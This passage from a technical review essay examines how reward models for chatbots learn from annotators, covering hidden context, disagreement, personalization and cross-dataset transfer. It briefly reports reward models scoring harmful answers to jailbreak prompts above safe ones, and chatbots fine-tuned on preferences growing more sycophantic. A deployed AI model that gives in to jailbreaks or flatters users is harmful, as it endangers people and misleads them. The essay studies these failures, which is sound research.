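Their main example concerns a minority with a strong preference. A chatbot helps high school students with college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of usefulness when an answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it helps by 3.2 units on average. But 80% of the labels favor the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions the grant 1.39 lower. The scores would be the same if the low-income students gained 2,000 units, because each label counts equally, however strong the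 preference behind it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model still ranks answers by their average usefulness if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. It can fail to do so when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone. Ignoring how strongly people prefer an answer does have an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

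They used the HH-RLHF dataset to test the effect of hidden context. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half of the dataset and the more harmless answer in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then used the models to compare a safe and a harmful answer to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into causing harm.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
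|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness, perhaps because ordinary requests resemble the prompts in the helpfulness half. If so, it learned from the prompt which standard to apply, and the strong claim is that reward models do the same with annotators. The two standards conflicted on jailbreak prompts, which resemble the prompts in both halves.

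Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide distribution can indicate conflicting labels. When they ranked answers by the low end of the distribution instead of the average, one of these models favored the harmful answer on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1%, with the same accuracy on helpfulness.

### What annotators disagree about

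Early studies mostly simulated disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined real disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators favored different answers, and at least one had a strong preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair.

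| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
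| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors explain only a minority of the disagreements, and the researchers conclude that most come from individual preferences. But they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. A large difference in length between two answers is a plausible reason for annotators to disagree, but it doesn't show that any annotator consistently prefers long or short answers.

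They also tested whether reward models score two answers closer together when annotators disagree about which is better. One reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings on a five-point scale, scored the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly favored opposite answers. Across the ordinary reward models, using a small gap to identify disagreement gave an AUC of 0.40 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

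These reward models did worse than the divided-pool example would suggest. A reward model that learned the 60–40 split accurately would give the pair only a modest gap. Real reward models are trained on only a few labels per pair and have to predict from the text whether a new pair will divide people. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the gaps smaller but didn't help identify the pairs that divided annotators. Even an accurate gap near zero would be ambiguous, because annotators may be evenly divided or may all consider the answers equally good.

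Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores did better, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.65 for the improved versions in *Diverging Preferences*. To do so, they needed data beyond wins and losses, such as ties and how strongly annotators preferred an answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later proved that pairwise choices alone can't determine both the average score and the spread of scores. For example, a 60% win rate could come from a small difference in quality with little disagreement or a large difference with a lot of disagreement. The paper's remedy is to also ask, for some answers, whether the quality exceeds a lower threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one.

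### Does an annotator have a stable taste?

Each annotator in the divided pool would make the same choice every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that real annotators are so consistent. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot. To look for this in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material twice. They counted a case as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their cases.

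There is reason to doubt that figure. Only 136 of the 683 cases (19.9%) were inconsistent. Both numbers could be right if a few consistent people supplied most of the cases. But the paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points over all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%. If four fifths of the cases differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average. The average was only 35 among the inconsistent cases that were exact repeats.

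Ghafouri and colleagues classified those 44 exact repeats and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In 14 others, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and rated it once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only repeats already known to be inconsistent, not PRISM's ratings in general.

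Inconsistent scores also matter less to a reward model than inconsistent choices. PRISM's participants rated competing answers side by side, so a person in a generous mood may raise all the scores without changing their order. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) adjusted a reward model's scores to each PRISM participant's use of the scale. This reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.58%, but accuracy in predicting which answer in a pair they preferred stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher.

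Removing inconsistent annotators can change what the labels favor. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, instead of choosing between answers. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

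Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels toward leniency. The rating scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then keep strict ones regardless of how carefully they judged. It is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

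Some individual taste seems to persist across judgments. He et al. tested whether their language model learned about a particular person from examples or just about the task. Given eight of the person's own judgments, it predicted their other harmlessness judgments with 50.1% accuracy, compared with 46.0% when the examples came from other people. For helpfulness, the figures were 52.5% and 48.3%. Guessing that the person agreed with the majority of the three people who judged each item was much more accurate, at about 80% for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness, partly because the person's own vote was one of the three.

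Lasting strain on annotators could also shift labels in a way that is neither individual taste nor random noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that such strain affects whole workforces, and they work through a hypothetical case. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a certain kind of answer. That kind of answer's win rate against an equally good alternative rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With β at 5, the idealized policy would then give that kind of answer 65% of the time instead of 50%.

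One hypothesis is that strained raters favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, and do so more the longer they work with distressing material. An audit to check this would require companies' records of what each rater saw and when. Outsiders could run a proposed pilot study that looks for unusually strong validation in public models' answers to distressed users. But this pattern wouldn't identify the cause, because a developer might have made a model comforting on purpose. The audit is still only a proposal, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation.

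### Telling the reward model who is choosing

Giving a reward model the annotator's identity, as in Geva and colleagues' test, is informative only if each person labels many examples and the answers they choose between differ enough to reveal their preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that the answers often don't differ enough. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their values with those expressed in the answers of 21 language models. The models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences, so annotators would often have no answer to choose that reflects what they prefer.

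The Community Alignment dataset was built from answers that express different values. Its 3,603 annotators, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 comparisons. The median annotator made 67, compared with 19 in PRISM.

If individual taste helps prediction anywhere, it should help here. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, selected 200 English-speaking annotators with a median of 225 preference pairs each. They took the internal representation of each answer from an existing Skywork reward model, a list of 4,096 numbers, and learned how to weight those numbers:

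score for annotator u = representation of the answer · (shared weights + u's own deviation).

The shared weights raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 3.0 percentage points over the original reward model, which scored 64.0%. The individual deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. They didn't help even for annotators with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new annotators, learning a deviation from five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the shared weights alone worked as well as they had for the original annotators. Individual deviations didn't reliably help on PRISM either.

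Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could find individual tastes by testing it on artificial ones. In an artificial population of 60 annotators, an annotator's own weights predicted their choices 40 points better than another annotator's weights did. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong tastes with as few labels per person as PRISM has, but it could miss weak ones. It could also miss tastes for features that Skywork's representation doesn't capture well, since Skywork trained that model to produce one score for everybody.

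Some earlier evidence for personalization now looks weaker. Eldagla and colleagues got lower accuracies for LoRe, a personalized reward model from 2025, than the LoRe team had published. In private correspondence, the LoRe team indicated that a bug in its data preparation had affected the published numbers. On the corrected data, LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the Skywork model it was meant to improve.

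Other studies test personalization where it is most likely to help. The benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps only prompts that a language model rated suitable for personalization, and only response pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly, so a gain on it is weak evidence of a gain on ordinary pairs. Extra information about the user can lower accuracy even in tests designed for personalization. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding user profiles lowered a small Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%, though it raised a larger one's from 57.5% to 60.3%.

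Annotators notice little difference when a chatbot is personalized to them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants after two years to talk to several chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot was trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and another also used a learned representation of each participant. Participants preferred both to an ordinary chatbot, but preferred the personalized one only marginally to the pooled one. Their tastes may have changed in two years, which would make personalization look less useful than it was. Fine-tuning on these preferences also made the chatbots wordier and more sycophantic. Pooled labels evidently reflect enough shared taste to change a chatbot's behavior, with or without information about the user.

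Harm ratings are an exception. *PluriHarms* found that aligning a model to individual annotators consistently worked better than aligning it to averaged ratings. But ratings, unlike pairwise choices, also reflect how strict a person is.

These results limit the strong claim that a reward model infers who labeled a pair. At most, the model could infer the annotator's identity from the text. If giving the model that identity doesn't improve its predictions, inferring it from the text won't either.

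*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) suggests that reward models pick up something about annotators even without annotator IDs. The study trained 25 reward models on different subsets of annotators, then compared predictions for the same pair between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. On Community Alignment, features of the annotator were the second-best predictor of this difference, mainly because the models did much worse on unseen annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

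Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized this trait through the annotators' prompts and preferences. But the random subsets should have left other members of the group in the training data. If the models had learned a taste the group shares, they should have done better on the group's unseen members. The models may instead have memorized individual pairs whose labels they couldn't otherwise predict.

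A small gain in accuracy from knowing the annotator also doesn't prove that annotators have the same tastes. In the first section's example, the crowd chose answer A 65% of the time and the LLM judge 45%, and knowing which of them chose raises the accuracy of the best guess from 55% to 60%. If A were better by 2.0 instead of 1.0, the crowd would choose it 83% of the time and the judge 69%. The best guess would then be A for both, so knowing who chose would not improve accuracy, even though their tastes for length would differ as much as before.

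The limit also applies mainly to individuals within one annotation source. Community Alignment's annotators all worked through the same platform, whereas LMArena's voters and PRISM's participants reacted quite differently to refusals. These personalization studies didn't test whether a reward model predicts better when given the source of each label.

The identity test doesn't rule out the weak claim that a reward model learns its annotators' average taste. The 3 points that Eldagla and colleagues gained from shared weights could come from learning the task better or from learning a taste that most of the 200 annotators share, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

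## Does a reward model trained on one source predict another's labels?

Researchers can look for tastes shared by a whole pool of annotators by training a reward model on source A's labels and testing how well it predicts source B's. The model is usually less accurate on B than on A, but only some of the possible causes involve the annotators.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Suppose A and B have labeled the same pairs and agree on 75% of them. A reward model trained on A's labels agrees with A on 80% of new pairs. How often should we expect it to agree with B?

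With only two answers to choose from, the model matches B if it matches A on a pair where the sources agree, or if it misses A's choice on a pair where they disagree. If its misses have nothing to do with whether the sources agree, it matches both on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of pairs and B alone on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, which makes 65%. In general,

expected match with B = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g),

where a is the model's match with A and g is the agreement between A and B.

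If a model predicts A's choices equally well whether or not B shares them, we should expect its accuracy to drop 15 points on B's labels. A score above 65% shows that the model does better on the choices B shares, so it tracks what the two sources have in common.

The drop also has a more direct reading. On pairs where A and B agree, the model matches both or neither, so those pairs cancel out. Only the disputed pairs are left:

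match with A − match with B = (1 − g) × (2v − 1),

where v is the share of disputed pairs on which the model sides with A. A drop of 15 points means that it sides with A on 80% of them. A drop of 5 points means 60%, and no drop means that it sides with each source equally often.

It's quite possible to see no drop between sources that often disagree. If A and B both report the same underlying preference but each slips at random 15% of the time, they agree on about 75% of pairs. A model that has learned the underlying preference then matches each of them 85% of the time. The agreement rate is a ceiling only for a perfect copy of A, which would match B on exactly 75% of pairs. (A quirk that both sources share causes no drop either.)

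The formulas require both sources' labels on the same pairs, but most transfer studies test on the other source's own dataset, where the prompts and answers also differ. A low score there is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), for example, public reward models such as Skywork's and Nvidia's matched people's choices on only about 58 to 63% of pairs with English prompts. The models may have learned other annotators' tastes, or these choices may just be hard to predict. A reward model trained on the same people's labels would help distinguish between these explanations.

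### Three datasets for helpfulness

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide that reference in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (labeled by crowd workers), HelpSteer3-Preference (recruited annotators) or UltraFeedback (GPT-4), and tested each model on all three. They did the same with three harmlessness datasets. They mainly studied large models trained on a smaller model's labels, but for comparison they also trained the large models on the original labels. Here are the accuracies of those comparison models, with Llama 3.1 8B first and Qwen3 8B second.

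| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6%, 71.3% | 67.8%, 65.4% | 71.5%, 75.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0%, 58.4% | 79.3%, 79.2% | 73.5%, 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7%, 63.0% | 71.3%, 69.7% | 77.3%, 77.4% |

Comparing scores across a row overstates the loss from changing source, because some test sets are harder than others. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scores about 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. Even the model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there, so about 7 points of the drop reflect a harder test and about 12 come from training on a different source. Comparing scores down a column measures the loss from changing source directly, because the test set stays the same.

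Le and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 5.2 points across all the datasets and both base models, which matches their full table of accuracies. This average combines a loss of 8.4 points for helpfulness with a loss of 2.0 for harmlessness.

The harmlessness figure is low partly because some of the losses are negative. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe answers, the Llama model trained on that dataset's own labels scored 89.3%. The one trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels scored 92.6%, and the one trained on RAIL, a dataset that rates answers on several responsible-AI criteria, scored 96.5%. Neither of these two was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, so their accuracy must come from what the sources share. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels was probably also weaker than it could have been, since a model trained on a small model's imitation of those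 labels scored 90.8%. Transfer was poor in the other direction, with the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF losing 7.7 points on Anthropic's labels and 9.9 on RAIL's.

Reward models lost 12.5 points on average when moved between Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, the two helpfulness datasets labeled by people, but only 6 to 7 points when moved between either of these and UltraFeedback, which was labeled by an LLM. This suggests that the main divide is not between people and LLM judges, since in that case the two human datasets should predict each other best.

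I think the texts are a more likely explanation than the annotators here, though the data can't settle it.

Preferred answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3, so the two human-labelled datasets are also the furthest apart in length. Anthropic's short answers may contain little of what the HelpSteer3 models learned to score. Always picking the longer answer would match about 59% of Anthropic Helpful's labels, and the HelpSteer3 models matched barely more.

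Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, answers, annotation protocols and annotators' preferences all change together, and that their experiments "do not disentangle the contribution of each factor to OOD failure" (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data).

Datasets also differ in how similar the two answers in each pair are. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from LMArena, and found that paired answers were much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. This may be why even reward models trained on HH-RLHF predict its labels poorly. The study tested each reward model on its own dataset and on the benchmark RewardBench, but not on the other datasets' labels. Models trained on UltraFeedback did best on chat, those trained on HH-RLHF did best on reasoning, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF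 did best on safety.

Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the training labels at random, and the reward models kept 79 to 95% of their accuracy. Random reversals shrink the score gaps but don't change the order of the answers, because if A wins with probability p, its win rate becomes 0.3 + 0.4p, which is still above one half whenever p is. Careless labeling in the training data is therefore unlikely to explain a large transfer loss, but a labeling quirk could, because it reverses the same kinds of pairs every time.

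### Weak labels and representation anchoring

In their main experiment, Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They split each training set in half and trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then relabeled the other half with probabilities, and the student, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned only from those labels.

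Three measures compare the student with its teacher. The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source they both learned from, and the out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another source. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the original source. With HelpSteer3 as the source, one method produced a Llama student that scored 10.0 points above its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but 15.7 points below it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.7.

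A model can score well on these measures and still predict labels poorly. The Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 matched only 53.0% of Anthropic Helpful's labels, so a student that beat it by 8 points would still be wrong on 39% of pairs.

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one source pushes a model's internal representations toward features that are useful only there. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student for drifting away from it:

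loss = preference loss + λ × drift.

The drift is the squared difference between the two models' last-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of each answer and summed over the two answers. With λ at 0.0001, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 matched 61.2% of Anthropic Helpful's labels, up from 54.4% without anchoring. Larger values of λ worked less well, presumably because they kept the student too close to the other model to learn the labels.

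Anchoring helped in most cases but didn't eliminate the accuracy loss from changing source. On other sources, students without anchoring were 6.4 points less accurate than models trained on those sources' original labels, and anchored students were 5.5 points less accurate. Only 0.2 of those 5.5 points came from the weak labels. The other 5.2 are a loss that also occurs in models trained on original labels when the source changes. The researchers applied anchoring only to students of weak teachers. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

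The improvement is consistent with reward models learning source-specific features that hurt their performance. It doesn't show whether those features reflect annotators' tastes or peculiarities of the prompts and answers.

### The same voters, different text

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, ran experiments that help show how much accuracy a reward model can lose when the annotators stay the same. They trained small reward models on English questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, with preferences derived from readers' votes. They then tested the models on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, so the votes behind the labels didn't change.

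The English-trained reward models scored about 4 points lower on average than those trained on the translations, with gaps ranging from 0 to 9 points. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the training texts in formal English. Reward models trained on the rewritten texts scored 4 to 7 points lower when tested on the original posts than models trained on those posts.

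A change of text alone can therefore cause a drop about as large as the 5.2 points that Le and colleagues found for a change of source. The two figures come from different models and tasks, so we can't subtract one from the other. The formal rewriting may also have removed slang or jokes that voters had liked, in which case the training text no longer contained what they had voted for.

Wu and Choudhury recovered nearly all of the performance lost on translations without any labels for the translated text. They trained the reward model so that a second network couldn't distinguish its internal representations of the English texts from those of the translations. They also derive an upper bound on the error on new text, equal to the error on the old text plus a term that grows with the distance between the two kinds of text. The bound assumes that the same preferences apply to both. If a different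 source labels the new text, the bound must also include the share of pairs on which the two sources disagree, which matching the texts can't reduce.

### Datasets that nobody labeled by choosing

How builders create a dataset's pairs can matter even more than a change of language. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets of questions about images. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from various models. For POVID, the builders inserted false details into good answers to create the losing ones. For RLHF-V, people corrected mistakes in a model's answers, and the corrected version counts as the winner.

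| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy drops by about 23 points on average when a reward model is tested on a different source from the one it was trained on, far more than in the text datasets. The reward model trained on POVID predicted POVID's own labels perfectly but did slightly worse than chance on people's corrections.

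Li and colleagues then removed the images. A reward model that never saw a picture still identified POVID's winning answers 99.5% of the time, and average accuracy over the three datasets fell by only 1.2 points. Since nobody can tell from text alone whether an answer describes an image correctly, the model must have used other clues. The details inserted into POVID's losing answers were often irrelevant to the question, which made those answers recognizable without the image. No annotator chose between POVID's answers, so the model could not have learned an annotator's taste and must have picked up on how the dataset's builders wrote the answers.

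Dataset size doesn't explain the differences in transfer. VLFeedback is the largest of the three, but a reward model trained on 3,000 of its 79,000 instructions transferred about as well as one trained on all of them.

The researchers also gave more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model failed on. Average accuracy on other sources rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training source fell by about one percentage point. So text-only clues caused a large part of the loss in accuracy on other sources. For VLFeedback, though, these clues may include GPT-4V's own preferences about writing, and the experiment doesn't separate those from traces left by the writers of the responses.

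### When taste is most of the task

Standards for humor vary more from person to person. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, compared human preferences from votes on Reddit jokes, paid assessors recruited through Scale AI, and users of Humor Arena, a website for comparing jokes written by language models. They had a language model compare the two jokes in each pair on features such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor, then fitted a regression to people's choices to estimate how much each feature counts.

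| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Reward models trained on Reddit votes were almost useless for predicting the other two groups' preferences. Those trained on the choices of Scale AI's assessors did much better, and predicted both other groups more accurately than they predicted the assessors themselves. This may be because the assessors' choices are noisier, which would make them harder for any model to predict.

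Changing the source causes an average loss of 14 points, compared with 8.4 for helpfulness. These models weigh only a short list of features, so they can't memorize a writer's phrasing, and more of the loss plausibly reflects differences in taste. But the jokes also differ between sources, and the datasets are small. The Humor Arena dataset has 2,543 comparisons, including ties that the researchers discarded. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that some features, such as a clear punchline, mattered in all three datasets, while others mattered only to particular communities.

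### The same text, different annotators

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) came closer to changing only the annotator. The researchers took existing human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and between answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, then had Google's PaLM 2 L label the same pairs. For each task, they trained two reward models from the smallest PaLM 2, one on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and tested both on held-out human labels.

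| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | AI labels that match human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The formula from the start of this section shows how much these reward models learned of what people and PaLM 2 share. If their misses were unrelated to whether the two sources agree, they would have to match PaLM 2's choices on 93 to 97% of pairs to score as well as they did on human labels. That is implausibly high. Le and colleagues' models, for instance, matched GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback only 77% of the time. So the reward models very likely predicted PaLM 2 better where people agreed with it. (The agreement rates come from smaller samples, and for summaries only from pairs on which people were confident, so the calculation is rough.)

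Even a reward model trained on a single judge's labels can agree with humans more often than that judge does. The smallest PaLM 2 matched human choices between summaries 62.7% of the time, and a reward model trained on its labels matched those choices 66.4% of the time.

The human-trained reward models still predicted human labels better than the AI-trained ones, by 2.4 to 8.2 percentage points. If both kinds of model were equally accurate on pairs where people and PaLM 2 gave the same label, the whole advantage would come from pairs where their labels differed. On those pairs, the human-trained models would match the human label more often than the AI-trained ones, by about 9 points for harmlessness, 23 for summaries and 27 for helpfulness.

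The annotator may not account for the whole gap. The human labels were plain choices, while the AI labels were probabilities. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different versions of PaLM 2. When both started from the same version, the gap was 4.5 or 6.3 points, depending on the version. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered about as much. When PaLM 2 received a short prompt instead of detailed instructions and a request to reason first, the reward model trained on its labels matched people on 77.9% of pairs, which almost closed the gap.

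Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model didn't reliably lead to a better policy. The short prompt gave the more accurate reward model but the worse policy. For summaries and helpfulness, people liked the policies trained with human labels and those trained with AI labels about equally. For harmlessness, they judged 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained with AI labels and 76% from the one trained with human labels, although the reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices better.

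Optimizing answers against one reward model also tends to raise their scores less under another reward model with different preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which one reward model guided a language model's answers and another evaluated them. The gain was smaller for a pair of reward models that disagreed more. Those reward models were trained on different datasets, so the result again doesn't isolate the annotator's effect.

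### An experiment that would isolate the annotator

To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the prompts, the writers of the answers and the annotators independently. They could take two sets of prompts, have two groups of writers each produce a pair of answers to every prompt, and have two annotation sources each label every pair. This gives eight datasets, one for each combination of prompts, writers and annotators. The researchers would train a reward model on each dataset, starting from the same base model, and test it on held-out pairs from all eight.

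The annotator's effect is then a difference between two scores on the same test:

loss from changing annotator = accuracy on B's labels after training on B − accuracy on B's labels after training on A,

with the same prompts and writers throughout. Keeping the annotators fixed and changing the writers or the prompts gives the corresponding losses for the text. The 12.5 points between Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3 could be split up in this way, although the parts needn't add up exactly, because the cost of a taste depends on how much the answers differ in the relevant feature.

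Each source should also supply a second group of annotators for the same pairs, to show how much accuracy falls when only the individuals change. For InstructGPT's labelers, accuracy fell by about 3 points. The instructions and the label format also have to stay fixed, or they become a fourth factor. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares human and AI feedback both as ratings and as rankings, which begins to separate the effect of the annotator from that of the protocol.

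The published studies each cover part of this design. Wu and Choudhury changed the text but kept the same annotators. Lee and colleagues compared human and PaLM 2 annotators on the same text, but they measured accuracy only against human labels, so they did not test how well each reward model predicts PaLM 2's labels. The experiments that swapped one LLM judge for another compared policies instead of reward models' predictions.

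Researchers could get the missing results without new annotation by training a reward model on each of MultiPref's three sets of labels and testing it on all three. If two groups of annotators disagreed on a quarter of 2,000 held-out pairs, the 500 disputed pairs would be enough to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, how often a reward model's preferences match those of the group it was trained on.

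## Do quirks spread to subjects the annotator never labeled?

A reward model scores answers to every prompt in the policy's training, including prompts on subjects that no annotator labeled. The transfer tests in the previous section mostly changed the annotator and the text together. This section covers whether a taste learned from an annotator's labels on one subject also affects the scores on another when the annotator stays the same.

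### Why a taste carries over

The part of a reward model that produces the score is typically a single linear layer. It multiplies each of the model's internal features of the text by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, A) = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

Some of these features, such as length, a confident tone or bold text, occur in answers on every subject. Suppose the crowd from the first section, which favors length by 0.2 per 100 words, labels only travel prompts, and the reward model learns that weight. If two medical answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the model will score the longer one 0.6 higher and predict that annotators would choose it 65% of the time, even though no annotator has compared two medical answers.

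The training loss covers only travel pairs, so it is the same for a reward model with a length bonus for travel alone as for one with a length bonus everywhere. But the narrow bonus requires a feature that combines length with travel, rather than length alone. The data favors the narrow bonus only if some labels come from a subject where the annotators don't care about length.

Different reward models seem to rely on the same general features. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies features for Markdown, including one for bold markers, inside a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Intervening on the same features in five other reward models also reduced their formatting bias on hard test pairs, but it lowered accuracy on easy pairs, probably because some of these models also use formatting as a sign that an answer is clear.

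An annotator's preference for or against a feature can spread only to subjects where that feature occurs. When Movva and colleagues reversed refusal labels, accuracy on math hardly changed, presumably because answers to math problems rarely contain refusals.

The labels on one subject can also fit two rules that give different results on other subjects. Wu and Choudhury built a puzzle in which a reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the fruit version, four items were fruits and one wasn't, so "not a fruit" worked as well as "unlike the others". All the labels were correct and reflected no annotator's preferences. Yet on other food groups, reward models trained on the fruit version often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

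Political statements provide a more realistic example. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts, removed the few political examples they found, and started from three sizes of the language model Pythia. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 had written on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements got the higher average reward. The direction varied by topic. The models favored left-leaning statements on labor unions and right-leaning ones on taxes.

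The researchers checked whether wording explained the lean by training a simple model on three-word sequences. That model showed a similar lean for one dataset but not the other three. Training on shuffled labels would show whether the facts matter or whether almost any training of these models produces the lean. Either way, a reward model's lean on an unlabeled subject isn't good evidence that its annotators shared it.

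The two-judge experiment proposed earlier would also isolate an annotator's taste in this case if both judges labeled only travel pairs and researchers compared the two reward models on medical answers. If the models' length bonuses differed by 0.4 on travel and 0.3 on medicine, three quarters of the difference would have carried over to medicine. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison.

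### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a quirk spreading comes from ChatGPT. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

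Most mentions of "goblin" were in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". ChatGPT's instructions for this personality were to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

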